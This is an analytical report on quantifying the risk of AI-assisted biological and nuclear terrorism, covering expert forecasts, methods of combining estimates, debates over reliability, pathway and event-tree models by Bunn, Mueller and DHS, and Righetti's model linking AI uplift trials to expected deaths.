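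The differences between the groups could also be partly due to chance. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's, the p-value was 0.065, and their other comparisons gave weaker evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes human domain experts as the most valid source of estimates and forecasters as a possible partial substitute. One trial is not enough to reverse that ranking, but it is a good reason to ask both groups. Virologists can explain which step is likely to fail, and forecasters may be better at turning that explanation into a number.

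The survey and the 2025 study together show that experts can err in both directions. They underestimated how soon models would do well in a written virology test and overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Experts who are wrong about AI progress have therefore not necessarily underestimated the danger.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their forecasts, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known outcomes. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

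Such a small change is reasonable because the question covered any outbreak that people cause, including a laboratory accident, and the trial did not study accidents or how many people want to attack. Suppose accidents and skilled attackers account for 0.2 percentage points of a forecaster's 0.3% estimate. Even if the forecaster halved the rest because of the trial, the total would fall only to 0.25%.

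Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for their forecasts if a repeat of the trial with newer models had a different result. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. Even that result would raise the median only about fourfold, while the first survey's quartiles differed by a factor of 200. A developer's choice of whom to ask could therefore affect the forecast more than the trial's result does.

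The forecasts were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

In the 2025 study, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the Active Site survey, yet the new group's median was 0.3%, even though its question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. The two groups contained different people, and some in the second may not have known about the test result. But people may also overestimate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds. Developers should be careful about using conditional forecasts to decide in advance how dangerous a test score would be.

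### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the same Institute. They asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or very roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and that of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* summarises an article that gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters, but the article is based on the same survey, so it is not a second measurement.

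These forecasts are mostly about war between states. The question closest to misuse was whether a non-state group would acquire a nuclear weapon before 2030. The median expert put this at 1% and the median superforecaster at 0.3%. The experts' quartiles were 0.002% and 5%, which differ by a factor of 2,500. Lugar's experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and most thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. Two decades without an attack may explain part of the difference, though the questions and the people also differed.

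The survey also shows how hard conditional questions are. Of the 151 experts and superforecasters, 50 gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons, although fewer than 5% of all forecasts had this problem. In a second survey, which was about policies, Williams and colleagues told respondents to count only a policy's effects and to ignore what it would reveal about relations between countries. Developers could give the same kind of instruction when they ask about the release of a model.

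In three workshops in 2024, Kwong and colleagues asked 36 experts to estimate the chance that a fictional clash with 25 deaths would escalate through several stages to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one scenario involving China, the estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one expert's estimates would mean a nuclear attack on the United States about every eleven seconds, while another's would mean a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

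Much of this comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. An expert who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, and one who gives each step 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion. The experts also disagreed about the route to all-out war, and the group had at least five different routes in mind in each scenario. They described escalation as very hard to predict, but their estimates implied, on average, a 70–75% probability that such a war would follow the route each expert considered most likely.

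The workshop participants agreed more about which steps mattered most. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much a 1% reduction in the chance of each step would lower the chance of an all-out war, and the rankings were fairly similar across the three workshops. Experts on AI misuse may likewise agree on which safeguard would most reduce the chance of an attack, even if their estimates of that chance differ a thousandfold, and this agreement is enough to make some decisions.

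### How to combine estimates

Somebody has to summarise the experts' answers. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic.

- The median is the third estimate, 0.3%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the five estimates and takes the fifth root: (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 × 5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.27%.
- The mean adds them and divides by five: 6.41 / 5 ≈ 1.3%.

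The three summaries react differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer:

| | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.3% | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| Highest estimate rises from 5% to 20% | 0.3% | 0.36% | 4.3% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.11% | 1.3% |

The median describes well what a typical expert thinks and how opinion changes between surveys. Williams and colleagues chose it for their nuclear forecasts because it is simple and extreme answers hardly affect it. This insensitivity is also a weakness, because the median would be the same if the most worried expert had said 50%.

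The mean suits a decision that depends on expected loss. If a developer considers each of the five experts equally likely to be right, it should use the average of their estimates as its probability. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the mean implies about 1,280 expected deaths a year, compared with 300 for the median. But one expert's estimate of 5% accounts for nearly four fifths of the mean. Before relying on the mean, the developer should find out why that expert said 5% and whether the reasons are good.

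The geometric mean is useful if all the experts are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It should not be the only summary in a safety decision, because one expert who is sure that nothing will happen can lower it a lot, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the danger of AI escaping human control, Bates argues that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, because the true risk is probably well below the mean. In the example, four of the five experts do give a figure below 1.3%. But a developer that ignored the fifth would be treating a possible 5% risk as impossible. The mean can still be the right number for calculating expected loss even if it is a poor guess at the true risk.

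The choice between the mean and the median of the experts' estimates can change the release decision. For example, a developer that had promised to delay any release with a yearly risk above 0.5% would delay if it used the mean and release if it used the median. The developer should therefore state which it will use before it sees the estimates, and publish the individual estimates alongside the summary.

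### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about human extinction caused by AI, not epidemics, but much of the argument applies to both.

Some researchers say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

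A good track record cannot show whose judgement to trust, because exaggerating a rare risk barely changes a forecaster's score on the usual measures. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When a rare event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said 0.01% gets 0.00000001. Both penalties are tiny compared with those for ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart by Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is also common, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

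Forecasters have more evidence about biological misuse than about extinction. There have been some past attacks, laboratory trials test part of the process, and forecasters can check their predictions about those trials against the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for a similar reason. But their objection to extinction forecasts still applies to the probability of an epidemic, because skill at predicting laboratory trials does not show that a forecaster's estimate of 0.3% is right, rather than 0.03%.

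They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess reasonable people could reject is not good enough. They acknowledge that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so this objection doesn't apply to a developer deciding about its own model. But the distinction between governments and developers is not entirely clear, because a release can also put people at risk who never agreed to it, and they could equally ask for a justification.

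The main reply is that a decision maker who refuses to give a probability still makes a judgement about it. Suppose a developer would accept at most 100 extra expected deaths a year, and fears an attack that would kill a million people. If it releases the model, it is acting as if the release adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of that attack, and writing that figure down would let other people dispute it.

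Describing probabilities in words can also mislead decision-makers. Williams and colleagues recall in their nuclear study that American military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others hold forecasters to account. This is true of forecasts of AI progress, but much less so of forecasts of catastrophes, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

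The reply is a good reason to write the judgement down, but it does not make the number reliable. Kwong and colleagues accept both points but still think forecasting is worthwhile, partly because it reveals how little anyone knows. They advise forecasters to give at most one significant figure and to state their uncertainty prominently. They also want decision makers to see the range of individual estimates and to ask advisers which route to disaster they think most likely, since two people can agree on a number for incompatible reasons.

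Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available, but points out that analysts can handle uncertainty without a single probability. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and beneficial on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is very hard for a developer to meet. A filter that sometimes blocks legitimate research would probably fail it, because if nobody was ever going to misuse the model, the filter would hinder research and bring almost no benefit.

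## Pathway models of biological and nuclear terrorism

An expert who gives a single figure for the chance of an attack has to weigh the number of attackers, their skill and the security they face at once. A pathway model splits the attack into steps, gives each step a number and combines the numbers into a probability or an expected loss. Other people can then see which step they disagree about. Analysts have built such models of nuclear terrorism since at least the 1980s, and the models' results differ from one another far more than the experts' forecasts of an epidemic do.

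### Scenarios and red teams

Most work on biological and nuclear terrorism starts with qualitative descriptions. A scenario describes one way an attack could happen, and a threat chain lists its steps in order, so planners can look for points where the police, a supplier or an AI developer could stop it. Scenarios and threat chains give decision-makers a list of places to intervene and a basis for exercises, but they don't indicate how likely the attack is.

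Analysts can easily leave out the scenario that matters, so the National Academies committee recommends considering a wide range of scenarios. It also warns against too much detail, because every added detail makes a scenario less likely. For example, "a group attacks a city" must be at least as likely as "a group of former soldiers attacks a port city with stolen material". Readers may not notice this, because a detailed story often feels more convincing than a vague one.

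In red teaming, people play the attacker and look for weaknesses. A successful attack shows that a route exists, which is strong evidence of a problem, but a failed one may only mean that the team lacked time or imagination. Neither result shows how often real attacks would happen, because the organisers asked the red team to try and nobody knows how many real attackers would.

### Risk matrices

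Governments often compare risks on a grid, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Recent editions of the British government's National Risk Register use five bands for each. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, measured over two years for malicious acts. The highest impact band for deaths covers anything above 1,000.

A grid like this lets ministers see floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on one page. When the evidence is weak, a band is less misleading than an exact figure, and the numbers attached to it make it less ambiguous than words alone.

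However, a matrix can rank a small risk above a much larger one, as Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Consider two invented attacks on the British grid:

- A biological attack has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill a million people, so it causes 1,000 expected deaths.
- A chemical attack has a 4% chance of happening and would kill 1,500 people, so it causes 60 expected deaths.

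Both attacks fall in the top band for deaths, but the chemical attack is two likelihood bands higher, so it looks worse even though its expected death toll is about 17 times lower. Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, as with terrorist attacks, and that a decision-maker could then do better by choosing at random.

The width of the bands is also a problem for decisions about AI models. If a release raised the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.02% to 0.18%, the risk would be nine times as high but stay in the same square.

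### Event trees

Engineers developed a more precise method to estimate the chance of serious nuclear reactor accidents that had never happened. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Each branch has a probability that depends on what has already happened on that path. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for paths that end in the same kind of harm. Probabilistic risk assessment combines these totals with estimates of how bad each outcome would be.

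Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, that the main cooling pump then fails one time in 100, and that the backup pump fails in one in ten of the cases where the main pump has failed. The chance of losing all cooling is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one in a million per year

The backup pump might fail only once in 100 ordinary tests. But whatever disabled the main pump, such as a flood or a power cut, may also disable the backup. An engineer who used the test figure would estimate one in ten million, which is ten times too low.

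The method suits reactors because engineers have tested thousands of pumps and valves. They can also assume that strengthening one part of a reactor won't make a pump elsewhere in it more likely to fail.

### The US bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied this method to terrorism in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, first completed in 2006, which covered 28 biological agents. The event tree ran from the type of group and its choice of agent and target, through production and the chance that the authorities would intervene, to the number of casualties. Experts estimated many of the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices. DHS then ranked the agents by risk to help the government decide where to spend money on defences.

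The National Research Council reviewed the assessment at DHS's request. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected its faults. The most serious fault was that DHS had treated the choices of intelligent attackers as chance events. The reviewers also found the model much more complicated than the data could justify.

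They also objected to DHS presenting the results as shares of the total risk. An agent that accounts for 40% of the risk may deserve a large budget if the total is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but hardly any if the total is one. Shares can help a government divide a budget, but not decide how large the budget should be.

DHS has since extended its work to chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. According to the National Academies, it now considers three kinds of attackers (international organisations, domestic groups, and small groups or individuals) and hundreds of agents, materials and devices. It excludes insiders at nuclear facilities because other agencies deal with them. Leaving them out is a large omission from any estimate of total risk, given the role of insiders in known thefts.

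### Attackers who choose

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, who both served on the 2008 review committee, developed its central objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). An attacker can study the defences before deciding what to do, so the probability of each choice depends on what the defender does.

An invented example shows how this misleads a planner. A group can attack by route A, which works 40% of the time, or by route B, which works 30% of the time. Experts estimate an 80% chance that the group picks A. The planner has enough money to lower the two routes' success rates by a total of 20 percentage points, split between them in any way.

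| Defence | Success on A | Success on B | Forecast with fixed choices | Result if the attacker picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Everything on A | 20% | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| 15 points on A, 5 on B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A planner who treats the 80% as fixed will spend everything on A and expect the group's chance of success to fall to 22%. But the group will switch to B, which gives it a 30% chance. Dividing the money between A and B would hold the group's actual chance below 30%, even though the planner would forecast a chance above 22%.

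Attacker-defender models find the better division by treating the problem as a game. The defender moves first, the attacker sees the defences and picks the most damaging attack, and the analyst looks for the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive best option. If *L*(*d*, *a*) is the expected loss when the defender chooses *d* and the attacker chooses *a*, the problem is to find

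min over *d* of [max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*)]

Brown and Cox also point out that attackers know things that the defender's experts do not. Suppose that 100 groups want to carry out an attack and only ten have the skill. An expert who knows this but cannot tell the groups apart will correctly give each a 10% chance of success. But if the groups know their own abilities and only the skilled ones try, nearly every attack will succeed. The expert's estimate is then far too low for the groups that attack, even though it is well calibrated across all 100.

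Game models also have weaknesses, because an analyst has to assume what attackers want and usually assumes that they see the defences clearly and choose well. Real groups make serious mistakes, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its anthrax. A model with a perfect attacker is therefore better for finding weak points than for estimating how often attacks will succeed. Attackers who meet better defences may also give up, which would make the defence more useful than the table suggests, or they may recruit more people and mount a stronger attack.

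### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

The best-known pathway model of nuclear terrorism is simple enough to calculate by hand. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two groups in the world were capable of an attack and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. He considered four ways of acquiring it:

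| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft involving insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Help from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance that an attempt to acquire the weapon or material succeeds. Bunn then put the chance that the group could turn what it had acquired into a working weapon at 40%, and the chance that it would deliver and detonate the weapon at 70%. The calculation has three stages:

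- Chance that one attempt leads to a nuclear explosion: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6%
- Chance of an explosion in one year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%
- Chance of an explosion in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 29%

Bunn estimated the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, including some of the wider economic and political damage, which makes the expected loss about $1.17 trillion per decade.

Bunn called these numbers one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Some look high even by his own account. He knew of three to six attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous 15 years, which would mean 10–20% a year for each of two groups, but he used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10–20%, the ten-year risk would be about 11–21%. The 20% success rate on the black market may also be too high, because none of the known cases of stolen material seemed to involve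 a real buyer, although police may be less likely to catch thieves who already have one.

The result matches the average forecast of 29% in the Lugar survey, but Bunn notes that this is a coincidence. A writer on Arms Control Wonk (2007), a friend of Bunn's, called the calculation plausible but rejected a claim that the risk was 20% a year, which would mean a nearly 90% chance of an attack within a decade. The absence of an attack since then is only weak evidence against Bunn's figure, because a risk of 3.4% a year leaves about a 50% chance of no attack in 20 years.

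The result depends on the model's structure as well as its inputs. In some earlier models, risk grew in proportion to the number of nuclear sites or the amount of material. Bunn instead assumed that a few groups make a few attempts and look for the weakest site. Under that assumption, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, but a single badly guarded building can add greatly to the risk. He cites research suggesting that structural choices like these usually affect the result more than input values do, but he did not test other structures himself.

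Bunn also used the model to compare policies. He assumed that better security would halve the success rate of thefts, reduce the success rate of black market purchases by 40%, and discourage a fifth of attempts. Under these assumptions, the ten-year risk fell from 29% to 14%. He concluded that securing or removing the most vulnerable material was among the most promising options, because guarding material is far easier for a government than finding it after a theft.

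### Mueller's twenty obstacles

The political scientist John Mueller reached a very different answer. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome to carry out a nuclear attack. If it had a 50% chance at each, its chance of overcoming all of them would be

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001, or about one in a million

Mueller thought a one in three chance of overcoming each obstacle was more realistic, which makes the chance of overcoming all of them about one in 3.5 billion. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he argued that exaggerated fear of nuclear weapons has led to many bad policy decisions.

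The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes the same case in more detail. A group would have to obtain material through people who might betray or cheat it, keep a skilled team working in secret for months or years, and then transport and set off an untested device. A failure at any step could prevent a nuclear explosion. Aum Shinrikyo had about 300 scientists and an estimated $1 billion, and it still abandoned its nuclear efforts after dozens of mistakes. The institute also emphasises the harm that overreacting can do, and gives the Iraq war as an example. The US government justified that war largely by the supposed threat from Iraqi weapons, and well over 100,000 people died in it.

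Almost all of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds, which Bunn put at about one in 18 and Mueller at one in a million. Even with Bunn's assumed rate of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's chance of success would give a yearly risk of only about one in 1.7 million.

A group facing 20 equal obstacles would need an 87% chance of overcoming each to match Bunn's 5.6%. The two men's results differ by a factor of nearly 60,000 because Bunn implicitly used 87% and the other used 50%. Neither figure seems absurd for a single obstacle, and no data exist to show which is closer to the truth. Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, calculated that a group facing ten obstacles, with an 80% chance of overcoming each, would succeed about one time in nine.

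Splitting a pathway into more steps can also bias the risk estimate downward. If an analyst thinks a group has a 50% chance of building a weapon and then splits the work into two equally difficult steps, each step should get about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. But an analyst who has no idea how likely each step is may naturally answer 50% for both, which lowers the total to 25% without any new evidence.

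Mueller also assumes that the group gets only one try at each obstacle. With three independent tries, a 50% chance of overcoming an obstacle becomes 87.5%, and the chance of overcoming all 20 rises from one in a million to about 7%, slightly above Bunn's figure. Some failures, such as arrest, are final, so assuming three tries at every obstacle is too generous. But a group whose first supplier cheats it may well find another, so an analyst needs to decide which obstacles allow more than one try.

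Part of the disagreement is about facts. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study that concluded a small group could possibly build a crude bomb if it had the material. The Cato Institute quotes physicists who think a group without state support could hardly do so. It also repeats a report that al-Qaeda's work never went beyond searching the internet, whereas the National Academies committee found that the group had tested conventional explosives for its nuclear project. Experts with access to classified information could probably narrow these differences, but not enough to close a gap of 60,000.

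### Is the number worth having?

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude that nobody can meaningfully put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. The estimates they found for the yearly chance of an attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. The lower figure is Mueller's chance for a single attempt, and Bunn cites the source of the higher one among forecasts for a whole decade, so the two are not quite comparable. Even after correcting for this, the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred million.

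Downes and Hobbs argue that such figures are misleading because they look scientific but rest on personal judgement. Two analysts can both follow the rules of probability and still disagree, and further calculation will not resolve the disagreement. Downes and Hobbs want researchers to use models to find out where experts disagree, and to study how terrorists make decisions and respond to security.

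Bunn partly agrees. He says that the risk cannot be calculated reliably and that the model is useful because it makes assumptions visible. The model can also help rank policies even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Halving the chance that terrorists acquire nuclear material roughly halves the risk, whether that risk starts at 3% or one in a million a year.

The total still matters for deciding how much to spend. With a loss of $4 trillion, a programme that halved the risk would save about $68 billion a year on Bunn's numbers. On Mueller's more generous figure of one in a million per attempt, with Bunn's rate of attempts, it would save about $1 million a year. If the programme cost $1 billion a year, it would be worthwhile if the yearly risk was above 0.05%. A government would only have to judge whether the risk was above or below that level, which is hard, but easier than choosing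 between 3.4% and one in 1.7 million.

### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the average chance of success at each step gives the wrong answer if the same attackers tend to succeed at all of them. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Now suppose that one attacker in ten is very capable and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 23.3% of the time. The average for each step is still 30%, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.233 ≈ 0.3. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all five steps is now

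0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 6%

This is about 25 times higher, and the capable tenth accounts for 99% of the successes. If experts estimated each step separately, the analyst would see no sign of the problem, even if every estimate were perfect.

The effect grows with the number of steps. Mueller's calculation uses 20 steps with an average chance of 50% at each, which gives an overall chance of about one in a million. If one attacker in ten had a 90% chance at each step and the average stayed at 50%, the overall chance would be about 1.2%, more than 12,000 times higher.

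An event tree can deal with this if the analyst asks the right question at each branch. The question is how likely an attacker is to succeed at the fourth step, for example, if they have already succeeded at the first three. The least capable attackers drop out early, so the chance of success rises from step to step:

| Step | Success rate if all attackers tried it | Success rate among those who reach it |
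|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 30% | 81% |
| 5 | 30% | 87% |

Multiplying the figures in the right-hand column gives the correct 6%. This is why the National Academies committee wants analysts to calculate a scenario's probability from a series of conditional probabilities. But conditional probabilities are harder for experts to estimate, because they have to imagine the kind of group that would have reached each step.

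Security measures can depend on one another too. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building that holds enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. If each fence had independently stopped 90% of intruders, only one in 1,000 would have got past all three. But the fences shared a weakness. To save money, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one. The combination produced about ten times as many false alarms, according to the National Academies, and the guards had stopped paying proper attention to alarms.

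Dependence between steps can also lower the risk. A large team may be better at building a weapon but worse at keeping a secret. Suppose half of all groups are large enough to succeed technically, and only the other half are small enough to escape notice. Multiplying 50% by 50% would give a 25% chance of doing both, but no group could do both. A model that treats the steps as independent therefore doesn't always underestimate the danger. AI could create dependence too, because an AI system that helps someone with one step may also help them with the next. Pathway models that include AI ability as an input have to account for this.

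### How governments use these methods

The US Congress asked for a study of how analysts assess nuclear risks, and the National Academies published the resulting reports in 2023 and 2024. The committee's task was to examine methods, and it did not estimate the risk itself. Bunn was a member until February 2022.

In 2023 the committee reported that analysts still disagreed about one of the routes in Bunn's table, deliberate help from a state such as North Korea. Some consider it a major part of the risk. Others think it extremely unlikely, because a dictator would be handing his most powerful weapon to people he does not control and could lose power if other countries traced it back to him. Bunn's 5% chance of success reflects the second view. The committee also said that the reasons why some states protect their nuclear material strictly and others do not "remain mysterious". Analysts therefore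 have little theory to help them estimate the chance of theft in a particular country.

The committee's 2024 report said a good risk analysis should start from a specific decision and the aims of the people making it, look for creative alternatives, and consider a broad range of outcomes. It should also show how the risk changes over time, and outsiders should be able to inspect its assumptions. The committee found many American studies of narrow questions, such as how attractive a particular material would be to terrorists, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war or terrorism.

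The committee also found gaps in the estimates of harm. The Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions concentrate on immediate effects that matter to military operations, such as blast damage and whether troops can continue their missions, and omit the wider social, economic and political effects. The agency responsible told the committee that nobody had formally required it to include them. An expected loss based on such models would be too low even if the probability were right.

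A more sophisticated method does not necessarily have more influence on decisions. US Strategic Command updates its qualitative assessment of nuclear deterrence daily and summarises it weekly for the defence secretary. Officials briefed the president on it at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The quantitative DHS assessment appears to meet at least some of the committee's standards, but the committee could not establish how the government uses it to set strategy across agencies.

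## Models that turn AI test results into estimates of harm

Suppose a trial shows that, with an AI model's help, ten more science graduates in every hundred can do laboratory work that an attacker would need. To estimate how many people the release might kill, a developer would also need to know how many such graduates there are, how many of them would attempt an attack, and what would happen if one succeeded. Estimating harm from a score on a question set takes another step, because someone first has to judge what the score means for people's success in a laboratory. Bunn's and Mueller's models of nuclear terrorism cover the other steps of an attack, but neither has a term for what an AI model can do.

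Righetti built a model with such a term for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. The model uses the result of an uplift trial to estimate expected deaths per year.

### Six numbers for three groups of people

The model covers one kind of event. One to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a science or technical subject, and everyone else. He counts only those who could afford the equipment. The model then needs six parameters:

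1. the number of people of each type
2. the share who are able to do the laboratory work
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police
4. the share of the remaining people who would try in a given year, which means at least a month of effort
5. the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

He first estimates the risk without advanced AI and then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months. In a planning study, it helps graduates write attack plans that national security judges give an average score of seven out of nine ("satisfactory"). Arrows in the table show how values change once AI has passed both tests, before any safeguards are applied.

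| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to do the work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, the chance of spread is 20% and the number of deaths is 2.5 million.

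The published tables label the third parameter as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but this is the wrong way round. The model starts with about 33,000 people with doctorates who are able to do the work and continues with 22,000 of them, so the parameter must be the share who get through, about two thirds. For science graduates, the report gives this share as 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text.

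With the values in the table, the calculation for science graduates with AI is

20,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.26 = 572,000 people who could carry out an attack

572,000 × 0.06 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.034 attacks per year

Adding the other two groups gives about 0.057 attacks per year, or one every 18 years. One attack in five spreads, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1.1%. Without AI, the same steps give about one attack every 120 years and a 0.16% yearly chance of an epidemic. If 50% of graduates and others overcame the practical obstacles instead of 26%, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2.0%.

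### Why the deaths do not multiply out

Righetti gives each parameter a range instead of a single value and runs 100,000 simulations, each of which draws one value from every range and multiplies them. The median yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% without AI, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI, the median is about 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%. Both medians are close to the results of multiplying single values.

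The simulated median number of deaths is about half what simple multiplication gives. A 0.16% chance of 2.5 million deaths is about 4,000 expected deaths a year, but the simulated median is 2,000 (146 to 35,000). With AI, multiplication gives about 28,000, while the simulated median is 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

The likely reason is that 2.5 million is a mean. He models deaths with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, over a range of 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal curve with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up. A result calculated by multiplying by the mean will therefore always differ from a median.

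The choice between the median and the mean matters for a developer, because an expected loss is a mean. If the simulated results also follow a lognormal curve, their means are roughly 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without AI and 60,000 to 80,000 with it. AI would then add at least 50,000 expected deaths a year, whereas Righetti gets 12,000 by subtracting one median from the other. He converts the 12,000 into about $100 billion a year, using an American government figure of about $8.75 million for the value of preventing one death. He concludes that this level of AI ability would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it would do so by a wider margin if the means were used.

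The online abstract of Righetti's work gives different headline figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year. In the full report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the median estimates of the people who reviewed his model.

### What the increase depends on

The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates. Righetti adds the others by judgement. He assumes that an AI system able to help graduates this much would also help people with doctorates and people without degrees, and that more people would try if they knew that success had become easier. Making the changes one after another shows how much each adds:

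| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.16% |
| 11% of science graduates able to do the work | 0.47% |
| Doctorates at 40% and others at 1% as well | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others willing to try | 1.14% |

The last change adds almost half of the total increase. On its own, it would have raised the risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%, because doubling the number of willing people matters far more when many of them are able. Righetti finds the same interaction in his simulations. If 10% of science graduates could do the work and nothing else changed, the median would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one graduate in a million were willing to try each year, but the number able to do the work stayed the same, the median would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

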